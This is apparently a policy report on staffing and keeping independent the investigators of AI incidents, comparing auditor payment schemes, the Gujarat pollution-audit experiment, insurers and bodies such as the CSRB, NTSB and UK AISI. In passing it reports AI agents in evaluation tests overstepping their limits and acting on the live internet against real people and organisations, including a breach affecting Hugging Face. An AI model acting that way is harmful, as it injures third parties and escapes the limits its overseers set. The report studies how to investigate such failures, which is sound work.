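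The government could also sign contracts now with several evaluation firms and pay them to keep experts available. LawAI's interviewees estimated that an agency could then place an order within weeks, whereas choosing a contractor from scratch can take up to two years. Federal rules require agencies to have employees who can judge a contractor's work, so contracts cannot fully replace permanent staff. The payments are wasteful if a firm has promised the same experts to several clients, so each contract should name the experts and require the firm to disclose its other commitments.

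Fellowships are good at finding people who want to serve. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 fellowship, though not all of them could necessarily investigate an AI incident. Most fellows would need supervision, which takes time from experienced people, who are already scarce. Keeping recruits can also be hard. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and by November 2025 a number had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid departure.

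Training would address the lack of skills. Accident investigators could learn how language models work, and machine learning researchers could learn to preserve evidence and interview witnesses. Both groups could practise on old transcripts, writing their own findings before reading the published ones. Training would take time, and good cases are hard to get because full transcripts contain trade secrets and methods of attack. A law that required developers to keep evidence could also require them to provide edited copies of it for training.

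AI tools can reduce the amount investigators have to read, as they did for METR's team at OpenAI, but experts have to check the tools' work. The tools also cost money. The team used $400,000 of computing on a single case, which would equal 4% of CAISSI's annual allocation. Better software might let a team of eight do the work of twelve, but it would be risky to assume that the eight could be less experienced, since a novice would be less likely to spot a plausible but mistaken summary.

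None of this works unless agencies can recognise good applicants. LawAI recommends that each agency first list the AI specialists it already employs, and that Congress pay for recruiters who understand the field. These are the cheapest of its proposals and the easiest to start without a new law, but they would mostly help the government find people who already have the skills.

### How to tell which limit is tightest

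Employers could find out which limit matters most by recording what happens to each candidate.

| Tightest limit | What employers would see |
|---|---|
| Money | Qualified people decline because of pay, and more of them accept the same job at a higher salary |
| Rules | People accept but withdraw during hiring or clearance, or because they would have to sell shares |
| Skills | Few applicants pass a practical test, and better-paid private jobs also stay empty |

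The test should resemble the work, so applicants could have two days to reconstruct a past incident from incomplete logs, including one misleading summary by an AI tool, and explain what further evidence they would demand. The number who passed would be more informative than the number who applied. Agencies should also record the number of days between each offer and the start of work, and ask people who declined where they went instead.

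Comparing employers would help separate the causes of vacancies. If METR and UK AISI filled similar jobs quickly while CAISSI could not, a skills shortage would be an unlikely explanation for the American problem. It would then help to check whether CAISSI's candidates were leaving over pay or during clearance. If all three had long vacancies at very different salaries, the skills would probably be too scarce for higher pay to solve the problem soon. UK AISI's extra £120 million could be a useful test because its pay system and entry rules already exist. If the institute creates more jobs and still cannot fill them, a lack of money was not the main limit.

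On present evidence, hiring rules are the clearest obstacle to bringing in American experts within days of an incident, because LawAI shows how long each step takes. The budget probably matters more for a permanent American team of about a dozen, since CAISI and UK AISI have both attracted strong people for less than the developers pay. A shortage of skilled people is likely to be the tightest limit if governments, auditors and licensed regulators all try to build large teams at once.

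## Whether investigators paid by the industry can be independent

Private firms may be able to hire investigators whom government cannot afford, but under most current arrangements the developer chooses the firm and often pays it. The developer can give a lenient firm more work and replace a strict one. If several firms compete for the same few developers, the lenient ones will tend to win clients, and the rest will have to relax their standards or close, even if nobody offers a bribe or lies.

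### How choice and payment favour leniency

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive can be. After an incident, a developer can hire either of two auditors. There is a 50% chance that the developer made a serious mistake, and a report exposing it would cost the developer $10 million in delays and lost business.

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $2 million | $2 million |
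| Chance of exposing a serious mistake, if there is one | 90% | 30% |
| Developer's expected loss from exposure | 50% × 90% × $10 million = $4.5 million | 50% × 30% × $10 million = $1.5 million |
| Developer's total expected cost | $6.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Auditor's cost of doing the work | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Auditor's profit | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |

Hiring the lenient auditor saves the developer $3 million. The strict auditor cannot win the job by cutting its price, because its whole fee is less than $3 million. It also earns less from each case because careful work costs more.

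The developer would hire the strict auditor instead if the public would believe only that auditor and this trust were worth more than $3 million to the developer. Reputation may be part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR. But a developer has less reputation to gain from a strict auditor when nobody outside the company has noticed the failure.

AI Frontiers points out that protection from lawsuits, which California's SB 813 originally offered, would make lenient auditors more attractive. In the example, it would increase the developer's savings from choosing the lenient auditor.

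Developers can influence investigators they don't pay. METR takes no payment from developers, yet it acknowledged that concern about future invitations had affected some of its drafting. Donors can have interests too. AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million by January, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its funders included Fathom, which promotes IVOs, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Current and former employees of frontier developers had also donated, but no executives had.

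### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether a different arrangement would help comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A certified auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors were probably reporting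 measurements they had never taken.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use a private audit firm. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
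- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

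Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

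The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The proportion of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Plants apparently cleaned up when an honest report could lead to a severe penalty. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, for exceeding a limit by less than half, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded one tenfold.

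The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or pooled payment achieved alone. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Some false reporting also continued. In the assigned audits, 39% of readings for particles in smoke fell just below the limit, compared with 14% when the engineers repeated the measurements.

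Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. According to J-PAL, a research network whose members ran the experiment, software now assigns auditors across the state, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who examines a plant. Plants still fund the audits, but they pay a fixed price and cannot use the money to reward a particular auditor.

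### What would carry over to AI

The most useful result for AI is that the same firms reported differently when the client could not choose them or set their pay. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The incentive they changed is the same as in the two-auditor example, but the practical conditions are much less similar.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it needed. But a government might find only five organisations able to investigate a frontier AI incident. If one had run the test that failed and two others worked for the developer, the government would have only two to choose from. Investigators would also deal with the same few developers repeatedly. Even an investigator whose assignment was secure might worry about losing a testing contract, free computing or a future job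 with a developer. A system that assigns investigators would therefore also need to limit their other business with developers.

Assignment also gives the lenient auditor no reason to work harder, since in the example it would still earn $1 million more than the strict one by doing less. If a second team re-examined one case in five and always found a missed mistake, it would catch the lenient auditor in 7% of cases and the strict one in 1%. The penalty for a missed mistake would then have to exceed about $17 million to make leniency unprofitable. If the second team examined every case, the rates would rise to 35% and 5%, and a penalty of about $3.3 million would be enough. Checking every case is more realistic for a handful of serious AI incidents than for hundreds of factories, but it would take up the time of investigators who are already scarce.

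An investigation is also harder to check than a pollution reading, which can be compared numerically with a second measurement. Two competent teams reading the same transcripts may disagree about why an agent acted as it did, as METR and OpenAI partly did over the Hugging Face breach. A fair system would penalize investigators for ignoring evidence or making claims they could not support, but not simply for disagreeing with the second team.

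Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's water and electricity for failing to submit an audit. Even so, around 30% of the plants in the experiment did not submit one in a given year, and the evidence suggests that the dirtiest plants were among them under the old system. If an AI developer could refuse an assigned investigator without a penalty, the developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse.

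### Rating agencies, Enron and Boeing

American lawmakers have responded to three well-known failures of this kind, but each time they let the examined company keep much of its control over the examiner.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower or the bank selling the bonds usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaging mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence of bias from a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Bond issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other, and the ratings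 differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

In 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for their work upfront, so that an agency would receive some payment even if the bank disliked its opinion. When Congress strengthened federal oversight in 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products, but the final law only required a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never introduced compulsory assignment. The SEC did make banks share their data with agencies they had not hired, hoping those agencies would publish their own ratings. Few did, because nobody was paying them. Giving rival investigators access to a developer's transcripts could fail for the same reason unless someone also funded the work.

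Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it both sources of income.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created a nonprofit oversight board that registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for the board. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change their audit firm regularly, but Congress required only the partners in charge of the audit to rotate.

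The board's inspections show that auditors' work still needs to be re-checked, even after two decades of stricter rules. The board found that 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 lacked enough evidence in some respect to support the auditor's opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately looks for risky ones.

The Boeing case went further, because the people certifying parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA were Boeing's own employees. During development, Boeing gave a flight-control system more power to push the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. A faulty sensor reading triggered the system before each of the two crashes, which together killed 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this certification work, later obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of respondents said they had perceived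 potential undue pressure.

In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do this work, required it to assign advisers to the people doing it, and introduced fines for managers who interfered. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. In 2019 the FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. When it restored part of that authority in September 2025, it had Boeing and FAA inspectors issue certificates in alternate weeks, which let it compare their work.

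The evaluators embedded at AI developers are more independent than Boeing's employees were, because the evaluators work for someone else. But the FAA case shows the risk of delegating work that the government can no longer judge. An agency that relied on outside evaluators would need enough engineers of its own to understand a change that a developer described as minor.

### Whether insurers would be stricter

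Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes giving the job to insurers, who lose money when their examination is wrong. He makes the argument in the AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, where he is a fellow. Frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would examine them or hire specialists to do so. It would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose the client if it set the premium too high. Its money would stay at risk for as long as the policy ran, so it would have reason to keep checking and to make cover conditional on repairs.

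Weil also explains that commercial product certification works better for electrical goods than it might for AI, because people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it would injure, so they want a reliable safety mark. Hugging Face, by contrast, was neither the developer nor a customer in the test that harmed it. Car insurance seems a closer parallel, because insurers pay for injuries to third parties and fund their own institute to rate vehicles.

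An insurer that covered all the frontier developers might also share lessons between them. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. A homeowner has little reason to pay to protect the house next door, but the insurer would have to pay if both burned down. An AI insurer could have warned its other clients after the first misconfigured test at Irregular.

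For this to work, the developer must be liable for the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance without liability would probably not make companies bear the costs they cause. Insurers must also be willing to sell the cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for permission to limit what they would pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Insurers often cannot see which models their clients run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still cannot check clients well enough to make them safer rather than just charge them for the risk.

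Very large losses are a deeper problem. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in a thousand chance each year that a developer causes $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer can pay at most $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $5 million. An inspection programme that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year. The insurer would save only $2.5 million a year in claims, so it would not buy the programme.

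Weil accepts that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor in a catastrophe that cost more than the insurer could pay. He wants public oversight of those risks to continue, and suggests making all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a disaster, as American nuclear operators do. He also expects insurers' ordinary precautions, such as better isolation of test environments, to reduce catastrophic risks.

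Others have proposed ways to put more money at risk. Trout (2024) outlines a programme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, in which investors would put up money and receive regular payments from a developer, but lose the money if a defined catastrophe occurred. Such bonds would increase the need for neutral investigators, because somebody would have to decide whether the catastrophe had occurred, and the investors would have a direct financial interest in that decision.

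A liability insurer also has a conflict of interest after an incident. Before an incident, it wants to find faults because they could lead to claims. Afterwards, it may have to defend its client against the victims, and it would save money if investigators concluded that the client was not to blame. It would also gain from a finding that the harm was caused by a failure the policy excluded. Either finding could be correct, but the insurer should not decide whether it is. Insurance therefore looks more promising as a way to pay for audits and require developers to keep evidence than as a way to choose investigators. The policy could require the developer to preserve its logs and admit a government-appointed team.

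### The reply from supporters of private regulators

Hadfield and Clark argue that competition need not lower standards, because a private regulator that attracted clients by tolerating danger would risk losing its licence and all its income.

Weil replies in AI Frontiers that government would then need people who could challenge the private regulators' technical judgments, and that having them would leave less reason to use private regulators at all. This slightly overstates the problem, because checking a sample takes fewer experts than doing all the work. Gujarat's auditors became far more accurate when the engineers repeated only a fifth of their readings. But with about five frontier developers, sampling would only slightly reduce the number of experts needed, and a licence test based on safety outcomes would not measure whether a regulator had written a candid report about its own client.

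A legislature could let developers choose their regulator for routine oversight while having government assign a different licensed firm to investigate any serious incident. If government also decided who got the next contract, the developer could not use it to reward the investigator. Firms would still have a reason to develop better tools, because government could assign more cases to those whose earlier work had proved sound. This arrangement answers most of the objection to investigators being paid by the industry, provided developers cannot offer the firms other business and officials do not assign cases to favour friends.

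### What independence would cost

The remedies have different costs, and some of them would make an investigation slower or reduce what a developer was willing to show.

| Remedy | Effect on speed | Effect on access | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, donors pay | Fast if the developer is willing | Can be generous, but only while goodwill lasts | The developer can withhold future invitations |
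| Government assigns an investigator | Slow unless it has checked a list of firms in advance | Needs a legal right to evidence | Few firms to choose from |
| A levy on all developers pays | No delay once the fund exists | No direct effect | The developer may still choose |
| Ban on other business with developers | Quicker conflict checks, but fewer firms available | Excludes people who already know the systems | Future jobs can still influence staff |
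| Insurer hires the investigator | Quick if the policy provides for it | The policy can require access | The insurer has an interest in the finding |
| A second team re-examines the case | Delays the final report | More people see trade secrets | Uses scarce investigators |

A levy is probably the easiest to introduce. If five developers split a yearly cost of $20 million equally, each would pay $4 million. That is 0.08% of $5 billion, the revenue at which the FRONTIER Act would require a company to retain an IVO. Developers would have to pay whether or not an incident occurred, so the money would be available on the first day of an investigation and would not depend on its findings. The levy would achieve little if developers still chose who received it.

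A government could get assigned investigators to a developer in nine days, as fast as METR and Redwood reached OpenAI, if it drew the next team in advance each quarter, checked the team for conflicts of interest and kept its name secret until an incident happened. The investigators would need longer to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for industries where auditors need time to get to know a client. An AI investigator could follow one developer for two or three years, though the two might become too close.

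The greater drawback of assigning investigators would be reduced access. A developer might give an assigned team only what the law required, without the extra visits and computing that OpenAI allowed METR's team. Assigning investigators without giving them legal powers could therefore make them more independent but less informed. A developer would have less opportunity to punish a team it disliked if it had to preserve its evidence and hand it over.

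### Testing independence by investigating twice

Nobody has yet measured whether AI investigators go easier on developers that choose or pay them. To test this, a second team could reinvestigate a random sample of cases. Someone other than the developer would choose this team, and it would see all the original evidence but not the first report. A third group could then compare the two reports without knowing which team wrote each. It would look for important evidence that the first team missed, and for mistakes by the developer's managers that appeared in only one report.

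The comparison would need some cases where the developer had chosen the first team and some where government had assigned it. Ideally, cases would be assigned to the two arrangements at random. Ten cases of each kind could reveal a very large difference, such as serious omissions in seven of one group and one of the other. To reliably detect a difference between omission rates of 30% and 20%, researchers would need roughly 300 cases in each group. Frontier AI may not produce that many serious incidents for years.

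Researchers could run a quicker experiment with old cases by giving many qualified people the same transcripts, telling half of them that the developer had hired them and might do so again, and telling the rest that a public agency had hired them. The psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues did something similar in 2013 with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the same offenders as more dangerous than those who believed the defence had. If AI investigators showed a similar bias, developers should not choose who investigates them. If they did not, the case for assigning investigators would be weaker but would not disappear, because a short experiment cannot reproduce years of depending on the same few clients.

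## Whether government investigators stay independent and competent

A public agency does not need a developer's business, but it relies on politicians for money, leaders and a mandate. Those politicians may want to protect the industry or punish one company in it, or they may lose interest. Public investigators can also fall behind the technology or grow too close to the engineers who explain it to them. Several American and British bodies have already had some of these problems.

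### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) is the closest thing the United States has had to a federal investigator of AI failures. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it was loosely modelled on the NTSB. It could not compel anyone to give evidence. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists 15 members from government and the private sector, with a Google vice president as deputy chair. They served part-time and kept their other jobs.

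The board completed three reviews. The last, from March 2024, examined how Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and stole tens of thousands of emails from US government accounts. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) quotes the review's conclusion that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft had learned of the breach from a customer. After the report, its chief executive told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) counts this as proof of the board's worth. Greene, who helped create the board and later sat on it, is not a neutral judge, but the report clearly did criticize one of the government's main suppliers harshly.

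Microsoft chose to cooperate, but Greene expects some other company to refuse. He wants the board to have a limited power to compel evidence, perhaps with approval from outside officials. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024) that the board should get subpoena power only after it became an independent agency with full-time investigators. Otherwise, she said, industry members could use a subpoena against competitors, and officials could use it to regulate indirectly. She said that if the NTSB worked the same way, its investigators would include Boeing's chief pilot and an airline's head of revenue.

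The board's position in government also caused trouble, because it sent its recommendations through the director of CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks. In late 2024 the board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into at least nine telecommunications companies, while CISA was still helping the victims. Some victims feared that CISA would pass on what they told it. Greene, who worked at CISA then, spent a lot of time assuring them that it would not, and thinks the link to CISA was perhaps the designers' biggest mistake. The ROOT CAUSE Act would repeat it by putting a new board inside CISA.

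In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo about ending "the misuse of resources". The department also removed everyone from its AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Because the order covered every committee, it is weak evidence that anyone was punishing the CSRB for its findings, but it did end the board's Salt Typhoon review. Federal agencies issued a technical warning about the hackers that August, but the board never published an account of how the intrusion had succeeded.

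A former DHS adviser predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the new committees would tell officials what they wanted to hear. Nobody can yet check this for the CSRB, because the government has kept the order that created the board but has not appointed any new members. The Augusta Free Press reported that four senators asked the department to fill the seats. On 20 November 2026 Rosenzweig complained that there was still no independent body to examine that week's failures at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, which some people suspected were related to AI. The public had only each organisation's own explanation.

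### Empty seats and lost staff

The Chemical Safety Board is better protected than the CSRB was because it rests on an act of Congress, which a president cannot revoke, rather than an executive order. It has still had long periods with too few members. From May 2020 until early 2022, only one of its five seats was filled. Unfinished investigations piled up, and a new board took until 2023 to clear them. During his first term, Trump repeatedly proposed budgets that would have ended the Board's funding, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 the White House again proposed closing the Board, this time by the end of September 2026, but Congress funded it in the spending law passed in January 2026.

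That record supports both sides. The Board has survived every attempt to abolish it, and companies still learn from its reports. But an investigator thinking of joining in 2025 would have read that the job might not exist in eighteen months. An AI agency competing with developers for staff could lose good candidates because of such a proposal, even if Congress was certain to reject it.

The NTSB has had a milder problem. Its staff fell 6.5%, from a peak of 445 in fiscal year 2024 to 416 on 30 September 2025. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) attributes the loss to retirements, other departures and the federal hiring freeze, and the agency expected more people to leave in 2026. Exemptions from the freeze had let it fill some posts in its investigative offices. Staffing was probably at its lowest earlier in 2025, since NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) gives 412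 employees on 1 June. In that request, the agency asked for $5 million less than the president had requested for it the year before because, under the hiring freeze, it could not hire fast enough to use the money.

The effect on its work is harder to see. The NTSB issued 127 safety recommendations in the year to September 2025, judging by the running totals in the two requests, so it was still producing results. It is unclear from these totals whether investigations took longer or whether the most experienced people left. The agency takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and says it needs a full staff to handle them. It also warns that it would have to cut safety staff significantly if Congress did not provide $42 million to move its headquarters. A large agency can absorb some staff losses, but in a team of twelve AI investigators, two resignations would remove 17% of the staff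 and possibly everyone who could rerun a model.

CISA, the proposed home of the ROOT CAUSE board, has lost far more. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, left in the first months of Trump's second term, including virtually all its senior officials, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Bhakta (2026), in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, reports that the cuts affected the teams that simulate attacks to find weaknesses, whose skills an AI investigation would need. Supporters say the cuts removed waste. In November 2026 the White House said that CISA had waived its hiring limits, added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more. Rebuilding the agency is taking much longer than changing the policy, and in September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance.

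### New names and new mandates

The American testing centre has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security, foreign AI systems and American competitiveness. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its leaders have changed as often. Collin Burns lasted only days as director in April, and Chris Fall, who led it afterwards, has since stepped down.

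Some of the work it would naturally do has gone to the security agencies. An executive order of 2 June directed the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests that identify models with advanced hacking abilities, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Classified testing makes sense for dangerous capabilities, but after an incident, investigators might be unable to tell the public whether the government had tested the model and what it had found.

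The UK institute has had steadier funding and staffing, but its legal position is no stronger. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that ministers created it in November 2023 without legislation, and counts two changes of mandate in the next 15 months. These look more like one change made in stages, from AI safety in general to national security, which the institute's new name then confirmed. Its scope no longer includes bias and discrimination. An investigator with that mandate might have to ignore an AI system that wrongly denied thousands of people a benefit, however badly its developer had behaved.

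Rost rates the institute "strained" on resilience, because nothing would replace it if it lost political support, and "failing" on its ability to correct AI systems, because it cannot compel a developer to do anything. If a developer refuses to provide a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament. Rost rates the institute higher on accountability because of its published reports. These ratings are one author's judgment, and the low ones don't mean that the institute has tested models badly.

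Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, now has much of the responsibility in the United States. He leads the Super Intelligence Force, and DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) describes him as also taking charge of broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. In November he began filling in as national cyber director after Trump removed Sean Cairncross, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). Trump has nominated a permanent cyber director.

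Intelligence agencies should be involved because they employ skilled hackers and linguists, can tell a foreign attack from a runaway agent, and have secure places to store a dangerous model. Developers are also likely to respond to an official who speaks for the president. But putting these agencies in charge of public investigations has serious drawbacks. They habitually work in secret, and they use the products, which gives them a reason to want reassuring reports about the models they rely on. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion article from the summer, says that NSA analysts were using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in classified networks until the administration forced the company to withdraw it.

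The article describes the dispute with Anthropic as more political than technical. This is opinion, but a developer in such a dispute would have reason to suspect any investigation the White House controlled, and a developer on good terms with the White House might expect an easy one. The top post has also been unstable. Earlier in the year, Trump withdrew Clayton's nomination and temporarily put a housing official, Bill Pulte, in charge. Three different people could have overseen a single year-long investigation.

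### When the public body is part of the incident

The UK institute disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. This put the institute in the same position as OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular, a problem that would exist under any government.

The institute's staff designed or approved the test, gave the agents their tools and set the limits that failed, so none of them should judge what went wrong. The minister responsible for the institute also has a conflict of interest, having just announced or defended a larger budget for it.

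The institute published an account of the incident and planned for METR to review it, which is better than many companies have done. But like a developer, it chose its own reviewer. If it had decided to keep the incident quiet, British law would have done little to help the public learn about it, because the UK has no effective system for reporting AI incidents, according to Rost. METR would also need the institute's consent each time it requested records, unless the government ordered full access.

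An agency that tests AI models will eventually have a test go wrong, but if it stopped testing, it would be less able to understand the next incident. The practical solution is to name a substitute investigator in advance, with the same right to evidence, for any case in which the agency supplied the test, approved the safeguards or used the model. Britain could use a small panel of transport accident inspectors, who would have no reputation to protect in AI testing. Outside AI specialists would work under them and help with the transcripts.

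### Current knowledge without capture

An agency could decline even if politicians left it alone for ten years. Someone who left a developer in 2024 has never worked with the training methods that produced this year's models, and a permanent official may know them only from what developers choose to explain. The easiest way for investigators to keep up is to talk to developers' engineers every week, but they may then come to share the engineers' view of which risks are normal.

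Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a policy research organisation, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who has to step aside. The Microsoft review shows how few experts have no connection to the industry. The deputy chair came from Google and could not sensibly lead the review, because Google competes with Microsoft in email. Dmitri Alperovitch took the role instead. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software, but had left years before.

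John Miller, whose trade association represents 80 technology companies, testified that some of those companies valued the wide view of threats that security firms bring to the board, while others feared that rivals on the board would be biased. The second group has the stronger case for frontier AI, because there are only about five developers and they all compete with one another.

Greene also raises the problem of what staff should do between investigations. Few organisations can retain a good team that has nothing to do. He points out that NTSB staff spend that time following up recommendations, studying trends and teaching. An AI agency's staff could also rerun old incidents on new models. This would keep their skills current with less help from developers, and might reveal that a supposedly fixed fault had come back.

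### Which safeguards would hold

The five bodies differ in what holds them up.

| Body | What created it | What the government changed | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRB | Presidential order | Dismissed every member | Nothing but the order |
| Chemical Safety Board | Act of Congress | Left seats empty and proposed closure | Investigations, with long delays |
| NTSB | Act of Congress | Froze hiring and removed a member | Investigations |
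| US testing centre | Commerce Department decision | Name, mandate and directors | Model testing |
| UK AISI | Ministerial decision | Name and scope | Model testing, with more money |

The two boards established by statute kept investigating. Five cases are too few to prove that the statute was the reason, since the NTSB is also old and popular, and everyone who flies benefits from its work. But closing either board would have required Congress to take part, while dismissing the CSRB did not.

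Fixed terms protect board members less than they used to. The law lets a president remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump still removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. That year the Supreme Court let him keep dismissed members of four other federal bodies out of office while they challenged their removal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in April 2026 he dismissed members of the National Science Board, which oversees the country's main fund for basic research, although they serve six-year terms. A new AI board should have fixed, staggered terms, but its designers should assume that a determined president can remove members early. It would be more useful to let members stay until their successors arrive, as NTSB members may, and to let career staff finish open cases if the board has no members. Those rules would have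 saved the Salt Typhoon review and shortened the Chemical Safety Board's delays.

Yearly budgets are a weakness because a year-long investigation almost always runs from one budget into the next. That gives a company under investigation, or its allies in Congress, at least one chance to get the money cut. A levy on developers could pay for a fund that the agency may spend without a yearly vote and that holds enough to finish every open case. This would protect investigators from Congress but not from a hostile director. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than through yearly votes, but in February 2025 its acting head declined to request the next payment.

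A duty to publish would be harder to evade if it had deadlines. The law could require the agency to publish the facts gathered so far after 60 days, an update every six months, and the file if it closed a case early. The agency could leave out classified and commercially sensitive parts, provided it noted what was missing and who had decided to withhold it. Under that rule, the CSRB's dismissed members would have left a public record of their work. Wheeler wanted the board to avoid classified information, which would make publication easier and allow more people to serve. A ban on classified information would be too strict for an AI incident that involved a foreign intelligence service, but it is a sensible starting point for other incidents.

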